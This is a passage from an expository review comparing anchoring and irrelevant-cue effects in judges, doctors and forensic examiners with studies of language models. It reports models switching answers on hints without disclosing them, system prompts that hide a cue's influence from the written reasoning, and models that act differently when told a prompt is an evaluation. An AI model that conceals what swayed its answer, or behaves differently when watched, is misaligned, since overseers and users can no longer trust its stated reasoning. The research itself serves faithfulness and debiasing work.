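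The anchoring index ranged from below zero, where estimates moved away from the anchor, to above 1. Vaccaro gives 0.3 to 0.6 as the typical range for people. A researcher could therefore pick a few reasonable-looking versions and report that models anchor like people, don't anchor, or move away from the anchor. The selection could include three models from different companies and so look like a test of whether the result holds generally.

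The full range probably overstates how uncertain the question is. The most extreme of 2,430 results will include some noise, and each version used only one question. Vaccaro presents the exercise as an illustration and doesn't estimate how strongly models anchor. The exercise measures only the estimates, so it provides no evidence about whether models disclose the anchor's influence.

Vaccaro proposes that researchers publish their prompts, models and planned analysis before collecting data, along with the number of variants they have already tried. For example, the result from the legal scholar prompt would be stronger evidence if Posner and Saran had predicted the sympathy effect, rather than finding it after several other prompts had failed.

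### Where models and people differ

In the war-crimes appeal, most of the models followed the precedent, while the judges followed their sympathies. Posner and Saran suggest that this difference comes from the models' training data. Published opinions present decisions as following from the law and seldom mention sympathy. A model trained on them may therefore learn how judges explain their decisions rather than how they make them, which could have kept GPT-4o from learning to act on sympathy.

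Posner and Saran doubt that this makes GPT-4o the better judge, since it decided much as the students did and few people would prefer students to experienced judges. Their point is fair for judging in general, which sometimes calls for departing from a rule. It is less persuasive on whether remorse should affect an appeal about the definition of a crime, where the students applied the law more faithfully than the judges did.

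Confidence also seems to relate to anchoring differently in models than in judges. Experienced judges were more certain about their sentences, but anchors still swayed them. In Owusu and Feldman's models, greater confidence went with less anchoring. The comparison is inexact because the judges described how certain they felt, whereas a model's confidence can be read from the probabilities it gives to possible answers. Those probabilities may therefore help identify when an anchor could sway a model, which a judge's stated certainty does not.

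Other human biases carry over to models less well than anchoring does. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* reports that in every model, four of the five others, including confirmation bias and loss aversion, leaned the opposite way from the human bias, though the evidence for a reversal was strong for only one of the four. Someone who checks a model only for common human mistakes could still miss a bias in the other direction.

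## How a cue reaches the answer, through the written reasoning or around it

A cue can change an answer by two routes without appearing in the reasoning. Suppose a professor's hint moves a model from answer A to answer B. On the direct route, the hint settles the answer inside the network, and the model then writes an argument for B that plays no part in the choice. On the route through the text, the argument leads the model to B, but the hint has biased the argument, for example by affecting which facts the model recalls or whether it rechecks a weak step. The model doesn't mention the professor in either case, and the two transcripts could be identical.

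Repairing a bad step in the written reasoning can change the answer if the cue acts through that reasoning. If the cue bypasses it, the model could still choose B even with all of the reasoning removed.

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, set three conditions for an answer to come from the written reasoning. The text must be enough to predict the answer (sufficiency), the prompt must add almost nothing to that prediction once the text is known (completeness), and changing the text must change the answer (necessity). They treat an unmentioned hint as a typical failure of completeness. That is right when the hint affects the answer without going through the text. But if the hint has made the text fully support B, the text alone predicts B and passes the completeness test without mentioning the professor, so disclosure has to be checked separately.

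### Cues that act inside the network

When a model writes nothing before its answer, a cue can only affect the answer directly. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, gave models four kinds of answer hint: a user's suggestion, an earlier answer planted as the model's own, an irrelevant fact about a wrong option, and a worked example with a wrong label. They read the models' answers at the point where the first letter would appear. They then reran the hinted prompts with a few attention heads (components that carry information from one position in the text to another) reset to the output those heads gave without the hint.

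In three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, resetting eight attention heads reversed 69 to 92 percent of the answer switches that hints had caused. Resetting eight random heads reversed at most 8 percent. In two models, resetting heads chosen without using one kind of hint still reversed 60 to 98 percent of the switches caused by that hint, so hints that look quite different to a reader seem to work through some of the same heads. In a larger model, Qwen-2.5-14B, the effect was spread over more heads.

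The effect of a numerical anchor can also be traced through a model. In *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman turned 100 estimation questions into multiple-choice questions with nine numerical options. They compared prompts containing the slot-machine number with prompts that had a string of Xs in its place, and measured how much the number increased the model's preference for the anchor option relative to the correct one. Then they searched for the smallest part of the network that could account for the difference.

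Connections between the model's components explained the anchoring effect much better than the components themselves. On a scale where 1 is best, the most reliable method tested scored 0.92 to 0.97 for connections, and its counterpart for components scored 0.60 to 0.71. Low and high anchors shared about two thirds of their most important connections, and connections found with one type of anchor worked almost as well for the other.

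Instruction tuning changed this pattern more than the direction of the anchor did. With low anchors, the top 5 percent of connections in the base Qwen model recovered 92 percent of the effect, but the connections that ranked highest in the instruction-tuned version recovered only 29 percent when used in the base model. A fix designed for one version of a model may therefore miss much of the pathway in another.

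Both experiments show that a cue can work when a model writes no reasoning, but not that it bypasses the reasoning when there is some. Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, studied models that do write out their reasoning. They trained probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity, to predict whether a model would follow a hint and then rationalise its answer. Probes applied before the model had written a word predicted this as well as a language model that read the whole chain of thought, and probes applied after the reasoning predicted it better.

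So a probe can partly predict the outcome in advance, but the written reasoning may still matter. The probe could be detecting that the model is unsure about a question and easily led, and such a model might reach the hinted answer either through its written reasoning or around it.

*Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) tests the role of the written reasoning more directly. It replaces the network's internal states at the positions of the reasoning and compares the effect with that of matched replacements elsewhere. For some combinations of model and task, the reasoning had almost no influence of its own, even when it looked plausible. Models tuned for reasoning tended to depend on their written reasoning more than larger models without that tuning.

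### Nudged reasoning

To isolate the route through the text, a researcher has to take the hint away and keep the sentences written under its influence. Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, did this with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained to reason like DeepSeek R1. They ran MMLU questions 100 times with a professor's hint towards a wrong option and 100 times without it. They kept 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more common. For each question, they picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and then:

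1. cut it off after the first sentence, after the second, and so on to the end;
2. pasted each shortened version into a prompt that contained the question but no hint;
3. let the model continue 100 times from each cut and counted how often it gave the hinted answer.

Any extra tendency to give the hinted answer must now come from the pasted sentences. The model gave that answer more often as it received more of them, and the increase was usually gradual, with no jump at a single sentence. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning. The hint slightly biases a long series of small decisions, and an unhinted model given the resulting sentences doesn't detect anything to correct.

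Small nudges can add up to a large effect even if no single decision looks strange. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hinted answer starts with a 10 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 9, and that each of 20 decisions raises those odds by a tenth. The odds end at about 6.7 to 9, a 43 percent chance.

One of these decisions is visible in the transcripts. Reasoning models often write "Wait" when they begin to reconsider, and the word appeared 30 percent less often when there was a hint.

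Some of the rise was inevitable, because Macar and colleagues chose chains that ended in the hinted answer, and any argument for B should make B more likely as it goes on. The rise was also gradual, which is more informative because it counts against the idea that a hint works through one glaring error that a careful reader could find.

Macar and colleagues also gave Qwen3-8B résumés for a mid-level IT job, changing only the candidate's name to suggest a different gender or ethnicity. They grouped similar sentences from the model's reasoning and measured how the chance of an interview changed after each kind. Remarks that a candidate was overqualified lowered that chance sharply, and remarks about something unrelated to the job, such as being bilingual, often lowered it too. The name affected which remarks the model made, which helped explain the bias in its decisions. This account also fits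 the janitor whose income counted as suspicious or strong depending on his race, and the giraffe estimate that Claude revised until it fell below the threshold.

### Whether an omission makes the reasoning unfaithful

If a hint affects the answer through the written reasoning, calling that reasoning unfaithful may be too harsh. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argue that many such explanations are merely incomplete, because a network's computation is spread over many components at once and any short account in words has to leave things out.

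They first reproduced the usual result. Three small models switched to hinted answers, and in at least 80 percent of the switches they did not mention the hint. They then applied two other tests of faithfulness to the chains of thought that did not mention it.

One test replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changes, the text affected it, and the chain passes. In many settings, more than 20 percent of the failed chains passed this test. For Llama-3.2-3B, as many as 60 percent passed when black squares marked the hinted option.

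The other test retrains the model to forget one reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the chains that could be tested this way passed. This is weaker evidence, because *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports substantial scores even when the model forgets irrelevant facts or scrambled words. Some chains may have passed only because forgetting anything disrupts the model.

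Zaman and Srivastava also report that a larger budget, meaning more attempts at each question rather than longer reasoning, raises mentions of the hint to as much as 90 percent in some settings. They sampled many responses to each question, kept those that followed the hint, and calculated the chance that at least one of 16 would mention it. That chance was close to 90 percent for Gemma 3 4B with the professor's hint. It stayed below 50 percent for the other two small models, and extra attempts made little difference for hints in metadata or black squares.

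We can infer little from this result about what a user would read. If a model mentioned the hint in 13 percent of its responses to every question, the chance of at least one mention in 16 responses would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89 percent, yet a user who asked once would see no mention 87 percent of the time. Zaman and Srivastava argue that the flat results for the other hints show a real difference between incomplete and unfaithful reports, but a very low rate of mention would also produce a nearly flat line.

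### Mediation analysis

Their best evidence comes from mediation analysis, which splits an effect into the part that passes through an intermediate step, here the written reasoning, and the part that doesn't. The researchers collect one chain of thought written with the hint and one written without it, then put each into a prompt with the hint and a prompt without it. The table shows, with invented numbers, how likely the model is to give the hinted answer in each of the four combinations.

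| | Reasoning written without the hint | Reasoning written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 10% | 40% |
| Prompt with the hint | 25% | 70% |

Adding the hint while keeping the old reasoning raises the probability from 10 to 25 percent, a direct effect of 15 points. Leaving the hint out but using the reasoning written with the hint present raises it from 10 to 40 percent, an indirect effect of 30 points. Together these account for 45 of the total 60 points. The other 15 appear only when the hint and that reasoning occur together.

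Zaman and Srivastava analyzed chains of thought that their grading model had marked as not mentioning the professor's hint. The hint still had a statistically significant indirect effect, meaning an effect through the written reasoning, for all three small models on all three sets of questions. The hinted reasoning also made the other options less likely, so it worked partly by steering the model away from its original answer.

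The hints influenced answers both through the written reasoning (the indirect effect) and around it (the direct effect). The direct effect was usually larger when metadata supplied the answer, and the indirect effect was usually larger when black squares marked it. Oddly, the reasoning that Qwen-3-32B, a reasoning model, wrote with the metadata hint made the hinted answer *less* likely once the hint was removed, so the model had followed the metadata despite its written reasoning.

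The grading model is a weak point because it found only 31 percent of the chains that the researchers themselves labeled as mentioning the hint. Some of the chains it classed as silent may therefore have cited the professor openly, which would push a model towards the professor's answer. Zaman and Srivastava reached the same conclusions when they repeated the three-dots and forgetting tests on chains with no hint-related words, but they don't describe that check for the mediation analysis. The transplant experiment supports them here, because Macar and colleagues picked their chains by hand.

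The argument refutes the claim that reasoning which omits a hint must be a story made up afterwards, but it doesn't help the reader. Someone who sees a plausible case for B still doesn't learn that a professor suggested B, so they can't discount the answer accordingly. The reasoning may even mislead the reader more while deserving less suspicion, as with the judge who sincerely cites the earlier thefts after a high anchor. Zaman and Srivastava partly accept this. They call the hint test a useful measure of what a model reports and don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful.

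### When using the cue takes several steps

A model can process a short remark in a single forward pass, the run through the network that produces one token, so it doesn't need to write about the remark. Duzan and Cooper Stickland tested what happens when the remark takes more work to use. They removed a plain statement that an airline's parent company had underpaid its staff and substituted a chain of facts: one company operates the airline, a second handles its planes on the ground, and the second was fined for withholding overtime pay. The actual chains were longer, and their facts were scattered through the prompt.

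They first checked that each model needed written reasoning to follow the chains. A chain was long enough if the model could connect each option to its fact when allowed to reason, but mostly failed when it had to answer immediately.

In the everyday choices, the detection rate rose from 12 to 51 percent. Both figures cover only the remarks that convert naturally into chains. Detection rose most in the models where it had been lowest, from 6 to 76 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 6 to 63 percent for Sonnet 4.5, while Grok 3 Mini rose only from 31 to 33 percent. Part of the Claude models' gain could come from their summaries, which are more likely to keep a long chain of facts than a passing remark. In the coding task, detection was already high and stayed about the same (84 and 82 percent).

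Even with the chains, the grading model missed about half of the switches. Six links were enough to make most of the models write out their reasoning, but Sonnet and Opus needed 15 because they could follow shorter chains without writing anything down. As models can do more in a single pass, fewer cues will force them to reason in writing.

How hard a cue is for a person to work out is a poor guide to which cues those are. Nearly all the models that Dhoot and Hao tested could solve small elimination puzzles without writing out the steps, but OLMo 3 32B and GPT-OSS-120B could not. Making a puzzle harder without changing its type usually had little effect. Anyone relying on written reasoning to expose a cue would have to test the specific model on the specific kind of task.

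### Steps that look important and steps that are

When a cue works through the written reasoning, a reader might hope to spot the sentences that carried its influence. In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) measured how well a step's effect can be judged from its wording. They had small Qwen3 models solve mathematics problems, then restarted the reasoning up to 50 times from each step to estimate the chance of reaching the original final answer. They defined a step's importance as the change in that chance when the step is added.

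In one geometry solution, two steps begin with the question of whether there is an error. The earlier step changed nothing, but the later one, which identified a wrong sign in a point's position, raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52 to 94 percent.

Such steps are rare. In the main test set, about 2 percent of steps changed the chance by clearly more than 10 points. Language models did poorly at picking them out from the text, and the best scored only a ninth of the maximum that noise in the measurements would allow. Training helped, but mostly for solutions that ended in a wrong answer, where the trained models reached about half of that maximum, compared with 10 to 20 percent for correct solutions.

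The measure somewhat understates how well these readers do. It counts a calculation as unimportant if the model would carry it out on every attempt, even when the answer depends on it, so a reader who marks the calculation as important isn't exactly wrong.

Du and colleagues also applied the measure to a cue. They gave Qwen3-1.7B 100 personal anecdotes in which most people had judged the author to be in the wrong, with and without a cue suggesting the opposite. The cue raised the share of responses that sided with the author from 37 to 95 percent and lowered the share that contained at least one important step from 58 to 15 percent. In their example, the answer was almost certain before the reasoning began.

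This result suggests the direct route but doesn't establish it, because the cue stayed in the prompt each time the model restarted. The model could have written a new biased argument on each attempt and reached the same answer through that reasoning. The transplant experiment avoids this ambiguity by removing the hint, but its hints were often much weaker than a cue the model follows 95 percent of the time. A strong cue may settle the answer at the start, while a weak one needs the full length of the reasoning.

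## Instructions to ignore the cue, reason longer or argue the other side

The easiest remedy for an unwanted cue is an instruction to disregard it. Courts rely on this remedy when jurors hear something they shouldn't. The judge tells them to disregard it, and American courts generally presume that they can. Courts often presume the same of judges, who may have to examine evidence before ruling it inadmissible.

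### What judges and jurors can disregard

Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski tested the presumption about judges in *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (2005). Their judges had trouble setting aside settlement demands, a privileged conversation between a lawyer and a client, an alleged rape victim's sexual history, a plaintiff's criminal record, and information that the government had promised not to rely on at sentencing. The information affected decisions even when the judges had just read a reminder that it was inadmissible or had made that ruling themselves.

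The judges could, however, ignore what a search had turned up when deciding whether the police had had good enough grounds for it. They could also ignore a statement obtained in violation of a defendant's right to a lawyer. *Smart people (like smart lawyers) can come up with very good explanations*, a 2011 blog post, reports that 20.7 percent of the judges who knew about a suppressed statement convicted the defendant, compared with 17.7 percent of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance.

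Results for jurors are similarly mixed. *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* pools 48 studies with 8,474 participants and concludes that the instruction does not eliminate the evidence's effect, though jurors may comply better if the judge explains the ruling. A lesson on limiting instructions from Stetson University (2025) quotes the analysis as finding that the instruction worked less well against prosecution evidence when the judge gave no reason or said the evidence was illegally obtained. Yet the judges themselves handled illegally obtained evidence best. Perhaps judges accept the purpose of the rule excluding such evidence, while jurors see it as a technicality.

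Most of this evidence was relevant. A plaintiff's criminal record may well bear on whether he is telling the truth, and the law excludes some such facts for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The judges' failures are therefore weaker evidence about attempts to ignore a meaningless number, which nobody has a good reason to use.

Banning the use of evidence also discourages people from admitting that it swayed them. Appeal courts have presumed that a trial judge gave improper evidence no weight unless there are signs otherwise. A judge who was swayed can therefore avoid the risk of reversal by not saying so.

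### Warnings about anchors

In *A New Look at Anchoring Effects* (1996), Wilson, Houston and colleagues studied the effect of numbers that people had no reason to use. In their first study, 116 students each drew a slip from a bag. Some slips had the number 1,930, which the students believed was random, and the others had no number. Some students who drew 1,930 compared it with the number of countries in the United Nations, and others compared it with the number of doctors in the local phone book. All the students then estimated the number of UN countries, and those who had drawn 1,930 gave higher estimates. Wilson and colleagues report that such effects are hard to avoid even when people are warned.

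Their explanation is that people can correct a bias only if they know it has occurred, want to correct it, know its direction and size, and have enough control over their answer to adjust it. A warning can tell them that the bias has occurred and perhaps make them want to correct it. But someone who learns that the number 1,930 raised her estimate still doesn't know whether to subtract 5 or 50.

*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* found that later evidence casts some doubt on the effect of purely random numbers. The argument about correction doesn't depend on that effect, because a judge who wants to disregard a prosecutor's demand has the same difficulty.

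### Telling a model to ignore a prediction

Lou and Sun tried the equivalent on OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models* (2024). They used twelve questions from a forecasting game called Play the Future, such as what the temperature in Ottawa would be on Sunday afternoon. Each prompt gave a useful fact, such as the temperature a week earlier, and one of two predictions attributed to people from the game, such as 60°F from Tom or 76°F from Sally. Each model answered 30 times with each prediction.

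Lou and Sun then added one of four instructions. The table shows the anchoring index averaged over the twelve questions. It is calculated from the differences Lou and Sun report, using means instead of medians.

| Instruction | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Ignore the prediction | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Think step by step | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| State general principles first | 0.92 | 0.85 |
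| Reflect on the reasoning and correct it | 0.87 | 0.80 |

None of the instructions helped noticeably, and GPT-4o followed the predictions slightly more with each one. With only twelve questions, the increases may be noise. The first instruction may also have made the prediction sound more authoritative, because it told the model to ignore an answer "from a PTF expert", whereas the prediction came only from "Tom from PTF".

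A model that relies on someone else's forecast after being told to ignore it is failing to follow the instruction, though without that instruction, relying on the forecast isn't necessarily a mistake. Both models are now old. Lou and Sun analysed only the numbers, so the experiment doesn't show whether the instructions changed what the models disclosed.

### Instructions that hide the influence

Duzan and Cooper Stickland measured both effects on newer models. They wrote system prompts (standing instructions that a developer gives a model before the user's message) like those a company might add to keep its product on topic. For everyday choices, they told the model to focus on price, timing, convenience and features, and not to get sidetracked by background details. For coding, they told the model in one version to acknowledge non-technical remarks briefly and then decide on technical grounds,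 and in another they called such remarks "background noise".

| Task | Instruction | Cue moved the choice | Influence detected in those cases | Moved but undetected, as a share of all choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday choices | None | 42.7% | 16% | 36% |
| Everyday choices | Focus on practical factors | 42.1% | 5% | 40% |
| Coding | None | 60.1% | 93% | 4% |
| Coding | Acknowledge, then decide on technical grounds | 48.5% | 69% | 15% |
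| Coding | Treat as background noise | 31.2% | 57% | 13% |

In the everyday choices, the instruction barely changed the cue's influence but removed most signs of it from the reasoning. With the instruction, detection rates were between 2 and 7 percent for all seven models, including GLM-4.7, which had started at 40 percent. The grading model flagged about 7 choices in 100 before the instruction and 2 in 100 after it, so a developer who checked the instruction by reading the reasoning would wrongly conclude that it had reduced the bias by about 70 percent.

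In coding, the instructions reduced the influence, and the second one roughly halved it. But the share of all choices that switched undetected more than tripled from 4 in 100. Some influence that the grading model would previously have detected therefore became invisible to it. If the instruction had only stopped the switches that models used to explain openly, the undetected share would have stayed the same.

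One of Duzan and Cooper Stickland's examples suggests how this happens. A user asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between two flights and mentioned that United had been reliable. Without the instruction, the model listed the reliability among United's advantages. With it, the model announced that it would focus on "the core practical factors" and decided on timing, since the United flight left hours to spare before a meeting and the other left 30 minutes. The remark still switched its choice to United. The argument about timing was sound, but the same timetable had not been enough to make the model choose United before the user made the remark. (Reliability is a sensible thing to consider when choosing a flight, so the fault here is in the explanation.)

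A model told to focus on practical factors can comply by giving practical reasons. It has much less control over how much weight it gives each permitted factor, and the remark can still influence those weights. Similarly, the judge who may not cite a criminal record can find other grounds in the file for a decision that the record has influenced.

The instructions do not make models hide everything. When the user openly told the model to act on the remark and conceal it, adding the same instructions barely changed detection, which went from 59 to 60 percent for everyday choices and from 94 to 95 percent for coding.

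In some of the undetected cases, the reasoning probably does mention the remark. One of the coding instructions asked the model to acknowledge it, and the grading model doesn't count a mention if the reasoning then dismisses the remark. Duzan and Cooper Stickland report that such dismissals account for a significant part of the drop in detection in the ratings task.

The result was similar but milder in the ratings task. The instructions named the proper criteria, such as argumentation and clarity for essays, and told the model to ignore other context. Across the seven models, the number of cues that shifted a rating fell by 14 percent, from 481 to 415. The number fell most for Grok 3 Mini, from 58 to 32, but rose slightly for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 44 to 54 for GPT-OSS-120B. Detection fell from 57 to 25 percent overall. It fell from 42 to 5 percent in medical triage, but only from 83 to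 69 percent for essays.

Stronger wording can reduce the influence much further. Duzan and Cooper Stickland compared eleven coding instructions using an earlier version of their grading model. The strictest instruction cut switches from 45 to 10 percent of choices, but the grading model detected the influence in only 2 percent of the remaining switches. As a result, undetected switches rose from about 6 to 10 in every 100 choices. The instruction is a large improvement for a user who just wants the best library, but a loss for someone who relies on the reasoning to catch the remaining cases. Anyone who adds such an instruction needs to rerun the paired prompts, since they would overestimate how well it worked if they judged only by the reasoning.

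### An instruction that removed the bias

An instruction of this kind worked completely in one of Betley and colleagues' experiments, the grading test in which both coding agents favoured answers with certain model labels. They told the agents to load only the columns "appropriate for a fair, objective assessment of answer quality".

The bias disappeared in Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, but not in Codex, running GPT-5.4. A stricter instruction to load only the question and answer columns removed the bias in both.

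The instruction probably worked because it had the agents choose what to read, rather than read the labels and then disregard them. An agent could therefore avoid the labels by never loading that column. Codex may have considered the labels appropriate for a fair assessment, or it may have loaded the whole file by default. Either way, the result is better evidence for keeping a cue out of an agent's context than for telling the agent to disregard it. An agent that the cue no longer biases also has no influence to disclose.

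Vaguer requests had mixed results. In the bet about giraffe spots and other quantities, Betley and colleagues found that adding "Don't give a biased answer" to the prompt reduced the bias of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 but had little effect on Opus 4.7. Two long system prompts did more, each cutting the bias of Opus 4.6 and 4.7 by more than half. One was the prompt that Anthropic uses in its own chat product, and the other emphasised transparency and opposition to deception. None of the three prompts, including the one about transparency, made the models consistently more open about their remaining bias.

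The most striking reduction came when Betley and colleagues told models, without giving any advice, that the prompt was part of an evaluation designed to test their behaviour. The bias fell almost to zero for Opus 4.7 at maximum reasoning effort. For Gemini 3.1 Pro it became negative, so the model favoured the bad cause. Models can evidently suppress much of this bias, and sometimes overcorrect. A debiasing instruction that leads a model to treat the prompt as a test could therefore look more effective in a study than it would be in ordinary use.

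### Arguing against the anchor

Selective accessibility, the idea that an anchor brings supporting facts to mind, suggests telling people to look for facts against the anchor instead. Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested this in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000). In their first study, experts in a real-world setting listed arguments against an anchor before giving an estimate, and the anchor affected them less.

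The second study found that the effects of the anchor and of the counterarguments are additive. To use invented numbers, if a high asking price raises an estimate by $1,000 and listing arguments against it lowers the estimate by $600, the estimate is still $400 too high. Arguing the other side offsets the anchor's effect without removing it, so it could also overcorrect.

Arguing against a cue helps disclose it. Someone who writes down three arguments against an asking price has at least recorded the price, so a reader knows to ask about it. But the record doesn't show how much the price still influenced the writer, and a reader may wrongly assume that the writer corrected for that influence.

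Arguing the other side also requires knowing which cue to argue against. That's easy when the cue is a price or a prosecutor's demand, but few people would think to list arguments against an applicant's first name.

The nearest test on models concerns the wording of questions. Lim, Kim and Whang (2026), in *DeFrame*, studied pairs of questions that express one stereotype in opposite ways, such as whether men are more rational or women more emotional. They define framing disparity as:

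framing disparity = bias on positively worded questions − bias on negatively worded questions

For questions about disability, Llama-3.2-3B scored −13.3 on the positive versions and 28.1 on the negative ones, a disparity of −41.4. A score above zero means that answers follow the stereotype. The average of the two scores would be only 7.4, which would make the model look much less biased than it is on the negative versions.

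*DeFrame* has the model rephrase the question the other way round, write guidelines for a fair answer, and revise its first response. Across eight models of at most 14 billion parameters, this cut the disparity by 92 percent and the bias by 93 percent on a standard set of questions about stereotypes. Other debiasing prompts reduced the average bias but did not reliably reduce the disparity, and some increased it.

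Those reductions are impressive, but the questions make them easier to achieve. Each scenario leaves out the information needed to answer, so "unknown" is always correct. A model that became more cautious for any reason would score better, and guidelines about fairness would tend to make it cautious. Lim and colleagues found that each stage of the method added to the reduction, so the alternative wording can't account for all of it. They also scored only the answers. A test closer to the human experiment would give a model a number, have it argue against that number, and then check both its estimate and its explanation.

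### Reflection and written reasons

Doctors who reflect on a diagnosis do something similar to arguing the other side. They list the findings for and against it, and the alternatives. In their 2010 experiment, Mamede and colleagues had the residents use this procedure to go back over the cases that resembled earlier ones, and accuracy improved. The residents were also seeing each case for a second time, so the procedure may not account for all of the improvement.

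Reflection can't help much with a diagnosis that never occurs to the doctor. If a triage note about heart failure keeps her from thinking of a clot, she has no reason to weigh the evidence for one. A checklist that includes a clot among the causes of breathlessness would prompt her to consider one whatever the note said. It would also record that she had considered a clot, but not how much the note had influenced her.

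Requiring a judge to write reasons might also reduce the influence of a cue. As Katz and Zamir (2025) describe in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, people expect writing to encourage more deliberate thinking, and they expect a judge who has to account for a decision to follow the law more closely.

The experiments already described give little support to that hope. In Brewer and colleagues' study of lung clots, having to justify their answers in writing did not protect doctors from the anchor. Spamann and Klöhn's judges all wrote reasons, and the defendant's character still swayed them. That experiment had no comparison group of judges who didn't write reasons, so the effect might have been larger without them.

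In four preregistered experiments, Katz and Zamir tested whether giving reasons makes people less willing to depart from a legal rule when it conflicts with fairness in the case at hand. Stricter rule-following would not in itself show that reasons protect against irrelevant cues, because a judge may have good grounds to consider whether an outcome is fair.

### More reasoning in models

Researchers can set how much effort a reasoning model spends before it answers. In Betley and colleagues' bet, Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 were all less biased at maximum effort than at high effort. When models had to pick a leisure activity at random, Opus 4.7 and 4.8 followed their own preferences at lower settings and showed no bias at maximum. Much of that difference may come from whether the models reasoned at all. At the setting just below maximum and without tools, Opus 4.7 wrote a chain of thought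 in only 1.7 percent of cases.

Among answers at a single setting, longer reasoning also went with less bias for most models, but this is weaker evidence that reasoning helps, because models reasoned for longer when their first estimate fell on the side of the threshold that would benefit the bad cause. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 finished on the good side in 92 percent of cases when it started on that side, and in 48 percent when it started on the bad side. Many long chains of thought therefore began with an estimate on the bad side and also ended there.

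The bias tended to grow within a chain of thought, and for every model the last estimate in the reasoning was more biased than the first. A higher reasoning setting can still produce less biased answers overall, but the extra steps also give a model more chances to revise a number until it supports the good cause.

Thinking before committing to an answer did not protect models in Duzan and Cooper Stickland's everyday choices either. Another of their system prompts told models to begin their reasoning with "Based on what I know, the clear winner here is". Switches fell from 43 to 33 percent, a bigger drop than with the instruction to focus on practical factors, while detection fell only from 16 to 13 percent. Naming a winner immediately may have tied the models to the option they already preferred. That helps when the cue is irrelevant but would do harm when the user has mentioned something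 important, such as a data breach.

Longer reasoning does not make a model more likely to mention a cue. In Chen and colleagues' study, the chains of thought that left out a hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it.

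## Removing, balancing or averaging out the cue

The coding agents that stopped favouring certain model labels did so by never loading the labels. Three procedures also don't depend on anyone resisting the cue. Removal takes the cue out before the decision, balancing sets it against an opposite cue, and averaging combines many answers in the hope that their errors cancel.

### Examiners who judge before they know

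A suspect's confession has no bearing on whether two fingerprints come from the same finger. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* describes an early experiment in which fingerprint examiners changed 17 percent of their own earlier judgments after hearing that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. Examiners routinely receive such information. According to *Biased and Biasing*, more than 40 percent of formal requests for forensic examination include whether the suspect has a criminal record.

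Some laboratories therefore have a case manager who passes on only what the examiner needs. In linear sequential unmasking, the examiner analyses the trace from the crime scene and records a conclusion before seeing the suspect's print. The examiner may then revise the conclusion within limits, but must document the change. This helps reduce bias and makes revisions visible, though one can't tell from the record whether a revision came from bias or from better evidence.

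Trials of these procedures have often found no benefit. Pena, Stoiloff and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of cognitive bias, examiner expertise, and stimulus material*, gave expert fingerprint examiners and students varying amounts of case information. Neither withholding the information nor redacting its irrelevant parts had an effect, apparently because the information had not biased these participants.

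Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Bias is persistent*, did find a bias and tested whether delaying the irrelevant facts would reduce it. In their preregistered experiment, 308 people, mostly without experience of risk assessment, applied a standard risk scale to a fictitious man convicted of rape. The irrelevant facts, such as his lack of empathy for his victim, made him look dangerous, but the scale didn't include them. All participants learned that the correct score meant a below-average risk of reoffending, then said whether their own assessment would match the score.

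| Irrelevant facts | Departed from the score | Cited case details for a higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Never shown | 48% | 0 of 106 people |
| Shown before the scale | 76% | 56 of 99 |
| Shown after the scale | 72% | 53 of 103 |

Withholding the facts made a large difference, but delaying them made almost none. Unlike the judges in the war-crimes appeal, these participants openly gave the irrelevant details as reasons, probably because nobody had told them not to use the details.

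Kukucka and Quigley-McBride objected that sequential unmasking calls for excluding irrelevant facts altogether. In *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, Oberlader and Verschuere reply that psychologists who assess offenders often can't do this because they have little guidance on which facts are relevant, and German law requires them to consider the individual case.

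A second experiment, *Blind to the Truth?*, had 467 participants score a victim's statement on four criteria and then judge its credibility. Background information about the case strongly biased the credibility judgment, whether participants read it before or after scoring, but did not affect the scores. Withholding such information at first can keep an initial judgment blind, but this helps little if the decision rests on a later judgment made with the information.

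### Prosecutors who read files without race

Blinding has worked in other settings, most famously in orchestras, where women did better when they auditioned behind a screen. *Blind Justice* (Chohlas-Wood, Nudell and colleagues, 2021) cites that result and reports a trial of masking in a large American district attorney's office.

Their software replaced race, hair and eye colour, names and locations in police reports with neutral labels such as "[Victim 1]". A prosecutor read the masked report and recorded a preliminary decision on whether to charge the suspect. A day or two later, the same prosecutor reviewed the full file and made the final decision, explaining any change in writing.

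Masking had no detectable effect on final charging decisions. After adjustment for differences between cases, the odds of a charge in masked cases were 0.9 times those in unmasked cases (95 percent interval 0.6 to 1.4). This is weak evidence against masking because the office had shown little sign of racial bias beforehand, only about 400 cases went through the masked review, and the trial was not fully randomised, since supervisors could reassign cases. Prosecutors also made the final decision after seeing the unmasked file.

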